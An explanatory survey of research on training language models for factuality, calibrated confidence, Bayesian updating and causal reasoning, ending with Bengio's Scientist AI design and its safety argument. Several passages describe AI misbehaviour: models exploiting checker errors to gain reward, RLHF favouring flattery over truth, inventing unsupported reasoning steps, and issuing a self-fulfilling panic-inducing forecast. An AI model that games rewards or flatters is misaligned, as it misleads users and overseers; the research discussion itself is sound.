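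For Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuning raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% across five question sets and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. The further round raised recall to 76.8% but lowered precision by one point. The final answers were 63% shorter. The model does seem to use its labels, since its answers became longer when the researchers switched unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the reverse. Despite the method's name, the test of the labels measured only discrimination. Calibration couldn't be checked because the model writes only "reliable" or "unreliable" and doesn't state a probability.

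Luo and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B with the two online rewards and found much smaller gains than the original papers. Precision rose from 60.2% before training to 60.3% with the VeriScore reward and 62.7% with Binary RAR. The results conflict most clearly on biographies, where Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, while Luo and colleagues found a slight fall from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two papers use different checkers, and researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as their own. The size of the gain from these rewards remains uncertain until someone repeats both experiments with the same settings.

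### Putting confidence into words

All these methods leave out or soften doubtful claims, but a reader may want to see them with a warning. The confidence has to go into the prose, because a single number beside the text wouldn't help much when the model has high confidence about a person's profession but low confidence about their birthplace.

*Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for prose by its effect on the reader. A text is linguistically calibrated if someone who relies on it makes calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition makes it possible to score a whole paragraph with a proper scoring rule.

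They first taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from the model and had a stronger model summarise them, using wording that reflected how often each claim appeared. For example, a claim that appeared in nine out of ten paragraphs might get the phrase "I am fairly sure". They then fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning. They took a question from TriviaQA and asked the model for a paragraph on its topic. A reader model used the paragraph to forecast the answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia. If the model writes "probably Canberra, though possibly Sydney" and the reader puts 70% on Canberra, the reward is −0.36. If the model states without hedging that it is Sydney and the reader puts 1% on Canberra,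 the reward is −4.61. Stating "Canberra" without hedging gets a reward close to zero, the maximum. Because the log score is proper, the model gets the highest expected reward when its wording leads the reader to the true probabilities.

Band and colleagues compared their linguistically calibrated model with one they had trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone. The calibrated model had a much lower ECE, measured on readers' forecasts, and was at least as accurate. This held for both simulated readers and human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew. The improvement also carried over to biographies, which were not part of the training.

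A hedged biography can still mislead. When asked about Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, the calibrated model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Its doubt was appropriate, but he was born in South Africa, which it didn't mention as a possibility. The calibrated models also tended to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right, and Band and colleagues think this partly explains the models' higher accuracy on biographies. Making less precise claims is a milder form of writing two safe sentences about Copernicus.

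LACIE (2024) trains against a listener that makes a decision instead of a forecast. One model answers a question in its own words, and a second model, the listener, accepts or rejects the answer according to how confident it sounds. Training favours correct answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. This suits a reader who has to either act on the answer or ignore it, but a decision is a coarser signal than a forecast. If the listener accepts any answer that sounds more likely than not to be correct, training treats an answer that conveys 60% confidence the same as one that conveys 95%.

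### Assertive prose beside an honest number

*The Polite Liar* (2025) objects that calibration training can leave a model's language uniformly assertive even when its numerical confidence is calibrated. A reader who relies on the tone would then be misled as badly as before.

The objection is correct for rewards on a separate confidence number, as the formula for RLCR shows. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right and on the stated confidence q. "Sydney is, of course, the capital" and "I vaguely recall that it is Sydney" both earn −0.04 if the model adds a confidence of 20%. The reward doesn't push the model towards the second wording, and RLHF may push it towards the first, since reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses.

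The objection is weaker against methods that base the reward on a reader's response. If assertive wording makes the reader too sure of a wrong answer, the model loses reward under Band and colleagues' method, and under LACIE the listener is more likely to accept the error. This protection depends on how the reader used in training handles a conflict between the wording and a stated number. A reader model that sees "undoubtedly Sydney (20%)" may use only the 20%, so the model being trained loses no reward for "undoubtedly". A person in a hurry may remember only that word. Band and colleagues' overall ECE doesn't show whether this happens, because it combines forecasts from numbers with forecasts from phrases such as "I am certain". A direct test would remove the numbers from the text and measure whether readers' forecasts stay calibrated.

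### Two goals that can move apart

Factuality training rewards a model for agreeing with sources, while calibration training rewards it for estimating its own error rate accurately. A model's agreement with sources can improve while its calibration gets worse, and vice versa.

Suppose that sources support 60% of a model's claims and the model states 60% confidence in each. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. After factuality training, sources support 80% of its claims, but it states them all with certainty. The share of unsupported claims has halved, while ECE has risen to 0.20. Now suppose instead that the original model loses some of its knowledge, so that sources support only 40% of its claims. If it lowers its stated confidence to 50%, it is less factual than before and overconfident. If it lowers its confidence to 40%, its ECE returns to zero, although 60% of its claims are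 now unsupported instead of 40%.

Band and colleagues' calibrated 7B model was far less factual than GPT-4, but its ECE was comparable to that of several GPT-4 baselines, so a developer who wants both factuality and calibration has to measure both. The main results for the VeriScore reward, Binary RAR and the checklist method don't include the calibration of confidence in long answers, so we can't tell whether those models' confidence came to reflect their remaining errors better or worse.

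### When the checker or the source is wrong

A claim can fail a check because it is false or because the search found nothing about it. VeriScore counts both as unsupported, so a model loses reward for true facts about obscure people. Binary RAR penalizes only contradicted claims, so a model can invent facts about the same people and keep the reward. Both rules are least reliable where documents are scarce, which is also where models are most likely to invent facts.

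Random checker errors affect an all-or-nothing reward more than they affect precision. If a checker wrongly objects to each true claim with a probability of 2%, a perfect answer passes 90% of the time with five claims but only 67% of the time with twenty. The reward therefore favors shorter answers even when the model could write a longer one without errors. By contrast, one false alarm among twenty claims lowers precision by only five percentage points.

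Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. A checker may accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 70% of a model's claims are true, the checker will accept 69% of all its claims, which is close to the true share. But training raises the acceptance rate, and the model can achieve this by making more true claims or more false claims of the kind the checker accepts.

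Testing with the same kind of checker won't reveal the difference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used one set of models to check claims during training and another for the final evaluation, which guards against the quirks of a particular model. But both sets followed the same procedure with the same search engine, so they could miss the same errors. The paper reports no human validation and cites the cost as a limitation. Min and colleagues put that cost at about $4 per response. Checking 200 responses would therefore cost about $800, which is little compared with the computing costs of such experiments, and would show whether human checkers also find a gain of 23 points.

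The choice of documents can also introduce errors. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each question before training. They found the pages by searching with the dataset's reference response, which came from a conversation with an OpenAI model. If that response omitted a topic, the pages may omit it too and so fail to contradict a false claim about it.

Even a perfect checker would reproduce the mistakes in its sources. Li, Wang and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025, so their truthfulness model may mark a claim about a later change of government as false until someone rebuilds the index and retrains the model. Retraining can't help when most websites repeat a falsehood, because every checker described here would count it as supported. A language model that correctly gave the falsehood a low probability would then get more reward by stating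 it.

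## Rewarding the use of evidence, including causal evidence

A fact-checker rewards a model when its claims match the sources, and a proper scoring rule rewards it when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Neither reward depends on how the model reached its answer, so the deferential model of 1543 could do well on both. To reward good use of evidence, a designer needs a standard for how much a belief should change given new evidence.

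### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule provides that standard. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a new drug works, which is its prior. A trial then reports a positive result. If trials like this one come out positive 80% of the time when a drug works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the model's new belief, or posterior, should be

posterior = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

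The numerator is the chance that the drug works and the trial is positive. The denominator is the chance of a positive trial, whether or not the drug works. After a negative trial, the same calculation puts the chance that the drug works at 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%.

After the positive trial, a model that jumps to 95% has overreacted, and one that stays at 30% has ignored the evidence. A single outcome doesn't reliably reveal these mistakes. If the drug works, a belief of 95% gets a better Brier score than one of 63%, so overreacting lowers the model's score only across many drugs, when some of them fail. Rewarding the change in belief could correct the model every time, but someone has to specify the right change.

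### Training on an ideal reasoner's guesses

In some tasks, a short program can compute exactly how much the evidence should change a belief. Qiu and colleagues (2026) used one such task to develop Bayesian teaching, which trains a language model to imitate an ideal reasoner.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and examines how the training changes a model. An assistant helps a user choose flights over five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed attitude to each of these, which the assistant can't see. The ideal program assigns a probability to every possible combination of attitudes, updates the probabilities with Bayes'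 rule after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, rather than on the flights that users actually preferred, which would have been the obvious choice. In the first round the program has no information about the user, so its recommendation is a guess. Even in the fifth round it picks the preferred flight only 81% of the time.

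Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the model trained on the right answers agreed 69% of the time. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is the chance level. This measure favours the model trained to imitate the program, and it doesn't show how often each model chose the flight the user wanted.

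A model probably learns better from the program's guesses than from the right answers, because the guesses contain less luck. In the early rounds, the right answer depends on attitudes that nothing in the conversation has revealed, while the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. With enough data the luck should average out, since the usual fine-tuning loss is the log score, a proper scoring rule, but using the program's guesses removes it from every example.

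### What Bayesian teaching changes inside the model

A model could imitate the program's recommendations without holding anything like its beliefs. To check, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a model's internal activations. Using the probes, they could read beliefs about the user's attitudes from the middle layers onwards in both trained models, and these were closer to the program's beliefs in the model trained on the program's guesses. They could read almost nothing from the original model.

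The researchers then tested whether the models used these beliefs. They blended in the average activation pattern from conversations where, for example, the user strongly disliked a high price. If a model uses its belief, its recommendation should change in the cases where the program's would and stay the same in the others. The researchers gave both kinds of case equal weight, so a model that ignored the edit would score about 50%. The model trained on guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on right answers scored 52%. A random pattern of the same size hardly affected the recommendations.

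In another test, the researchers put the beliefs that the probes had read out into the program's formula for choosing a flight, bypassing the rest of the language model. For the model trained on guesses, agreement with the program rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. For the model trained on right answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had learned something about the user that it didn't use when choosing a flight.

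Both models also passed a basic test of Bayesian reasoning. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in, and shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either model's accuracy. The model trained on guesses was better at tracking how uncertain it should be about which flight to choose. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the program's, compared with 0.30 for the other model.

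### Learning which evidence to ask for

The flight assistant receives its evidence automatically, but a doctor or an engineer has to decide what to test. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses its questions. The program calculates how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction.

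They used three puzzles. In one, the model tests hidden electronic circuits and then states what they do for every input. In another, it asks a user to compare pairs of films and then recommends a new one. In the last, it guesses a secret word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter. They trained one copy of the model to imitate only the program's questions and decisions, and another to write out the program's current beliefs before each action:

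| | Circuits solved | Best film recommended | Average guesses to find the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 3% | 32.0 |
| Trained on actions only | 92% | 9% | 19.2 |
| Trained on beliefs and actions | 93% | 35% | 3.4 |
| Bayesian program | 100% | 41% | 2.3 |

Writing down the beliefs made a large difference for films but little for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution. For films, the model trained on actions alone had asked fairly informative questions. When the researchers applied Bayesian inference to its conversations, they recovered much of the program's success, so the model had collected the evidence but couldn't turn it into a recommendation.

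The skill didn't carry over to new kinds of puzzle. After training on two of the puzzles, the model did no better on the remaining one than before training. Li and colleagues note that Qiu and colleagues reported transfer from flights to other recommendation and shopping tasks, but those tasks are much closer to the original one. Li and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so small differences between conditions may be chance.

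### Detecting entrenchment without an answer key

For most questions, nobody can write the ideal program, because nobody can list every hypothesis and say how likely the evidence would be under each. Researchers can still check a consequence of Bayes' rule.

Before the drug trial's results arrive, the model's belief has a 38% chance of rising to 63% and a 62% chance of falling to about 10%. Its average future belief is 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10%, or 30%, which is where it started. This holds for any prior and any evidence. A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect its belief to rise or fall on average. If it did, it should have made that change already. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

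*Martingale Score* turns the property into a measurement. The researchers collect a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fit the line

change in belief = M × prior + constant

The slope M is the Martingale score, and it should be zero. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, whatever the question. With a score of 0.1, for example, claims that start at 80% might rise to 83% on average while claims that start at 20% fall to 17%. The paper calls this belief entrenchment.

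To get the beliefs, a separate model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim. The questions came from prediction sites, from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions), and from decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine learning conference. These are the scores for ordinary step-by-step reasoning without special instructions:

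| | Forecasting | Paper review | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.089 | 0.142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0.104 |

All of these scores except GPT-4o's on forecasting differ significantly from zero. Each score is for a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over several. At the average ChangeMyView score of 0.103, a 20-point gap between two starting beliefs would grow to about 33 points over five steps if the rate stayed constant.

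Asking the models to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with an instruction to favour their initial view. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. But those scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, so they are too noisy to show that debate removes entrenchment.

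A positive score could also have a harmless cause, such as a model opening cautiously and stating a firmer view after more thought. That alone would not explain why higher scores went with worse answers in forecasting. Settings with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while settings with a score around 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. The researchers did not establish such a link for paper review, and ChangeMyView has no right answers, so the evidence for entrenchment is weaker in the two areas where the scores were highest.

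Random errors by the GPT-4o judge can't explain the positive scores, because they push M down. If the judge rates a starting belief too high, for example, the later change will look too low. But the judge could push M up if it mistakes confident wording at the end of an argument for stronger belief. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, who each rated about 20 problems.

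*Martingale Score* suggests using the measure as a training objective but doesn't try it. As the only reward it would be flawed, because a model that never changes its mind, or changes it at random, gets the ideal score of zero. Expected calibration error has a similar weakness. A designer would have to combine the Martingale Score with a reward for accuracy, but the open-ended questions where the measure is most useful often lack known answers. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

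### When the evidence comes from outside

The Martingale experiments tested how models respond to their own reasoning, while *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how they respond to passages they are given. It measured how the stated confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o changed when they were given short passages, some of them on school-level science questions. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 85% with no passage and 94% with a correct and relevant one. A passage that contradicted the correct one lowered it to 83%. A passage about something else lowered it to 71%, although irrelevant evidence should leave a belief unchanged. GPT-4o's averages followed the same order but spanned a narrower range.

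The models also had trouble with unreliable sources. Some passages gave the right answer but presented it as a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5 adopted answers from these passages, which raised its accuracy from 67% to 85%, but its stated confidence hardly changed.

These results are only a rough test of whether models follow Bayes' rule, because the confidence refers to whatever answer the model gives. If a model changes its answer after reading a passage, the two confidence figures are for different claims. A stricter test would measure the model's probability for the same claim before and after it reads the passage.

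Search agents, models that look things up before answering, must judge evidence many times in a single task. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined how this training affects the intermediate steps. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, with and without a few worked examples in its prompt, to four search agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. A language model labelled the steps of 28,493 searches for whether the evidence found so far was clear and sufficient, and whether the search results supported each reasoning step.

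Reinforcement learning improved the agents' timing:

| | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but didn't answer | Overall timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

The trained agents guessed much less often, which mattered because their answers were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and only 8.4% of the time without it. But they also more often failed to answer when they had good evidence, and the overall error fell only slightly. Shao and colleagues call this overall error "calibration error", although it measures when an agent answers, not how confident it says it is.

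The model prompted with worked examples, however, scored 0.27 on grounding, the share of reasoning steps that the search results supported. This was higher than any of the agents trained with reinforcement learning, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the training degrades grounding. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a better prompt produced better grounding than reinforcement learning did.

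This result is unsurprising given the reward. If an agent invents a fact halfway through a search and still reaches the right answer, GRPO makes the invented step more likely along with the rest of the response. But a low grounding score doesn't always mean the agent invented something. All the agents scored below 0.2 on steps that planned the next search, and a plan is often about something the agent hasn't found yet. The best agent reached 0.63 on steps that summarised the results. A designer could use the claim checks from factuality training to reward each supported step, but Shao and colleagues only evaluated existing agents and didn't test this.

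### How a calibrated model can be wrong about causes

So far the evidence has concerned whether something is true. Many practical questions are about what an action would do, and these require a different kind of inference from the same records. Suppose a hospital has treated 400 patients with a drug and left another 400 untreated:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 240 of 300 recovered (80%) |
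| Severe cases | 150 of 300 recovered (50%) | 40 of 100 recovered (40%) |
| All patients | 240 of 400 recovered (60%) | 280 of 400 recovered (70%) |

Overall, treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones. But among both mild and severe cases, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for treated patients. The overall comparison reverses because doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with severe cases, who were less likely to recover anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

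Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, distinguishes three kinds of question someone might ask about these patients.

Association describes which things occur together. Suppose 60% of patients who receive the drug recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients. A model that gives these percentages as the two groups' chances of recovery is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But anyone who reads the difference as the drug's effect will conclude that the drug harms patients.

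Questions about intervention are about what would happen if someone changed something. Half of the 800 patients had mild cases and half had severe ones. If severity is the only thing that affected both who got the drug and who recovered, then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug, and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% would recover if no one did. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, even though patients who took it recovered less often overall.

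A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that turned out some other way, such as whether the drug would have saved a patient with a severe case who went untreated and didn't recover. Even a perfect trial wouldn't settle this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Very different answers fit the table exactly. If the drug never harms anyone, it would have saved 10 of every 60 such patients, or 17%. If it helps some patients and harms others, the figure could be as high as 50 of every 60, or 83%.

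A model that also uses severity can state 90%, 50%, 80% and 40% for the four groups, which improves its Brier score from 0.225 to 0.195. A Brier reward would therefore push the model to use severity, as long as the records include it. But the reward wouldn't train the model to calculate the drug's effect from those four numbers.

The right calculation depends on how the numbers came about. Suppose the hospital recorded severity after treatment, and the drug had made many cases severe. The table would be the same, but if the patients were otherwise comparable, the overall comparison would be the right one and the drug would cause harm. A model gets the same calibration reward whichever explanation it uses, because both predict the same records.

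The problem comes from the records, not the scoring rule. If a coin flip had decided who got the drug, about half of each group would have had severe cases, and a calibrated model would have stated 70% for treated patients and 60% for untreated ones. Rewarding predictions of experimental results can therefore teach a model about the effects of those interventions, while rewarding predictions from ordinary records generally can't. Most of the text and data that models learn from doesn't come from experiments.

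### Training on causal questions

Experiments are expensive and counterfactual outcomes are unobservable, so researchers use artificial systems whose rules they know. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated networks of ten yes-or-no variables, each of which depends on up to two others. The model receives the whole network, including its probabilities, and must calculate the distribution of one variable after an observation, an intervention, or an observation combined with a hypothetical change. An answer earns the main reward only if it is within 0.01 of the correct distribution.

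They compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, training each model on one kind of question. When the test used the same kind of question as the training, the better method was:

| | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR |
| Intervention | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR |
| Counterfactual | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised |

RLVR did better than supervised training in the two larger models when the test used a different kind of question. It also did better on questions with more variables, while supervised models tended to do better on simple ones.

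RLVR can reinforce only what a model sometimes gets right. The 3B models tried to work through the calculations before training but rarely succeeded, and after training they guessed instead. The larger models learned to remove variables from the calculation one or two at a time, and less often made mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. On counterfactual questions, Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt the standard method, which links the actual situation to a hypothetical copy of it. Describing the method in the prompt made little difference.

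The comparison gives RLVR an advantage unrelated to its reward, because the RLVR models reasoned in text before answering while the supervised models had to answer immediately. On association and intervention questions, a 32B model that reasoned but was not fine-tuned on the task did better than the 32B model fine-tuned to answer directly. Some of RLVR's benefit therefore comes from reasoning before answering, and only the improvement beyond that comes from the reward.

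Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, trained models that do reason, using supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes a small program that simulates a causal system, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the answer to any question about interventions or counterfactuals. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so the model can't answer from what it already knows about the world. A second model attempts the questions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the solutions that turn out to be correct, starting with systems of two variables and working up to eight. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

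| | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, no causal training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no causal training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The model never trained on systems with medical names, so something it learned carried over to them, but only partly. Qwen3 4B, which is newer and slightly larger, did better on the medical systems without any causal training.

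A 3B model failed under RLVR in Lu and colleagues' experiment but improved in this one. The tasks differ in many ways, but the gradual increase in difficulty may partly explain the improvement. A model that can't solve a ten-variable network may still solve some two-variable ones, which gives training some correct answers to reinforce. Astorga and colleagues found that training on progressively larger networks worked better than using the same number of questions on only the smallest or only the largest.

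Neither kind of training teaches a model to discover causes, because both prompts describe the causal system completely and the model only has to calculate its consequences. In the hospital example, this is like telling the model that severity influenced the doctors' choices and the drug didn't influence severity, after which the ten-point benefit follows by arithmetic. The model doesn't have to do the difficult part, which is deciding which causal explanation is true when the records fit both. CauSim also accepts any counterfactual outcome consistent with the observations. For the patient who didn't recover, it would accept either "yes" or "no" if both were possible, so it doesn't reward the model for giving the right probability.

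### From puzzles to scientific evidence

The flight, circuit, film and causal network examples all have a known set of possibilities and an exact answer, but scientific evidence seldom does. Someone weighing ten studies of a drug has to judge whether the trials were well designed, whether they share a flaw and whether negative results went unpublished, and no program can compute the correct posterior to use as a training target. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor trained on attributed statements, is one attempt to approximate such a posterior without exact answers to train on.

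Astorga and colleagues ran one of the two training experiments that come closest to real science. They turned the NIH Stroke Scale, which doctors use to score the severity of a stroke, into a simulator. A model trained on 8,000 questions from the simulator did better on new questions than a model trained on 400. However, the simulator contains the rules for adding up the score, not evidence about what causes strokes or which treatments work.

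Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment on overconfidence comes closer to rewarding the use of causal evidence, because its reward compared the model's probabilities with real laboratory results. These results are outcomes of interventions, so a calibrated prediction describes a causal effect. The experiment shows that a reward can calibrate predictions about real interventions. But the model didn't have to read conflicting studies or revise an earlier estimate, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward can teach a model to weigh evidence.

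Forecasting rewards score a probability against a later event, and their advantage is that they use real questions and real evidence. They would be most informative about causes if the events were the results of randomised trials. A designer could ask the model for a probability before and after it reads each earlier study, then score every estimate against the new trial's result. None of these experiments trained a model this way or showed that training improves how a model revises its beliefs in response to published research.

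## Training a predictor on attributed statements

The training methods described so far try to correct a model that has already learned to imitate text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to replace the imitation. Under his proposal, Scientist AI, a model would learn from the start to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given everything in its training data. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that training is very unlikely to give such a model harmful goals of its own.

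### One sentence through the pipeline

The first step, which LawZero calls contextualization, rewrites the training text so that every record is true. In an example from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the false statement "the Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", with details such as the date and the book. Bengio and colleagues call an attributed statement like this a communication act. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are recorded as plain facts.

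The claim inside the record becomes a latent variable, which the model has to infer because nobody has observed it. A component called the Explainer proposes reasons why Ptolemy might have written the sentence. These must include the possibility that the claim is true, and can include others, such as that he trusted an earlier astronomer. The main component, the Predictor, gives each possibility a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities until they explain the records well. The target is the Bayesian posterior under a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions.

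Some invented numbers show what this could achieve. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, then reads a hundred church texts that make the claim. Each text would make it 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. If the model treats the texts as independent judgements, its probability rises to 99.6%. If it infers that they all copied one authority, it counts them as a single text and its probability rises only to 51%. The model then sees measured planetary positions that are four times as likely if the Earth orbits the Sun. Its probability falls to 98% in the first case and 21% in the second.

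So attribution alone would not have fixed the deferential model of 1543. The model also has to correctly explain why people wrote what they did. Bengio expects training to reward correct explanations. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the model need not conclude that the Earth is flat just because many people claim it is, since a group with shared false beliefs explains the data better.

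A user can then ask the second model whether a claim is true or whether a given speaker would make it. The model gives a 21% probability that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it might give a 90% probability that a churchman of 1543 would say so. Bengio criticizes ordinary language models for answering only the second kind of question.

Before releasing an answer, the system checks whether doing so could cause harm. The 21% would pass this check. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

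### Why outcomes stay out of training

Bengio and colleagues attribute models' unintended goals to two stages of ordinary training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, including how they pursue their goals. RLHF then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, so flattery can score higher than the truth.

Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't fully solve this if the predictions can influence events. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

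Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if a model publishes a forecast of 50%, but a forecast of 95% would start a panic and raise the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are calibrated. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so training on the outcomes would teach the model to publish the forecast that starts the panic.

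Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing the model's answers. The Predictor still learns to forecast those effects. It might have to estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced 95%, but it gets no reward for choosing that announcement over 50%. When several forecasts would each come true, separate code chooses between them using a rule that people can inspect. Later events can go into the dataset for a future model as ordinary records.

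This restriction still allows some rewards for correct answers. RLCR scores a model on questions such as what the capital of Australia is, and the model's answer can't affect which city is the capital. Such a reward doesn't create the incentive in the bank example. Even so, Bengio doesn't plan to use reinforcement learning for the Predictor.

Rewarding real outcomes can also expose mistakes that every written source shares and that a human judge may share too. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that a model can't identify causes without either acting or making causal assumptions, and that reinforcement learning lets it act. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The poster answered that a model relying on human descriptions would only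 index existing knowledge.

The hospital records in the previous section, which fit both a ten-point benefit and a ten-point harm, support the post's point. But they show only that someone has to run an experiment, not that the Predictor must. Its dataset can include randomised trials, and Bengio and colleagues would let separate code search for information and use tools. If there is no trial, Fornasiere and colleagues would have the Predictor average over the competing theories. If it gave the two explanations equal weight, it would predict an average effect of zero, which reflects its uncertainty but doesn't help the doctor. The Predictor also can't learn from new results until its next training run, whereas a model that learns by acting can test its guesses as it goes.

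### The safety argument

The formal argument concerns a harmful event that the designers name in advance. The system withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of that event, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds by more than a second limit, compared with a system that never answers. For the kinds of harm Bengio and colleagues consider, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly.

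They group all possible predictors by their loss, which measures how far they are from the correct posterior, and rely on two premises:

- Before training, dangerous predictors make up at most a fraction R of any group.
- Training multiplies that fraction by at most C within any group.

It follows that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The bound holds in every group, and therefore overall, as long as the argument's premises are true.

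The paper's argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

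Bengio and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise flattery as harmful, and that failure caused all 10,000 errors, R would be at least 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss.

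The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariance. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the problem to Go. If only one move in a hundred is good each turn, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making a hundred good moves in a row. Go programs learn to win because training rewards winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that without a reward for causing harm, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

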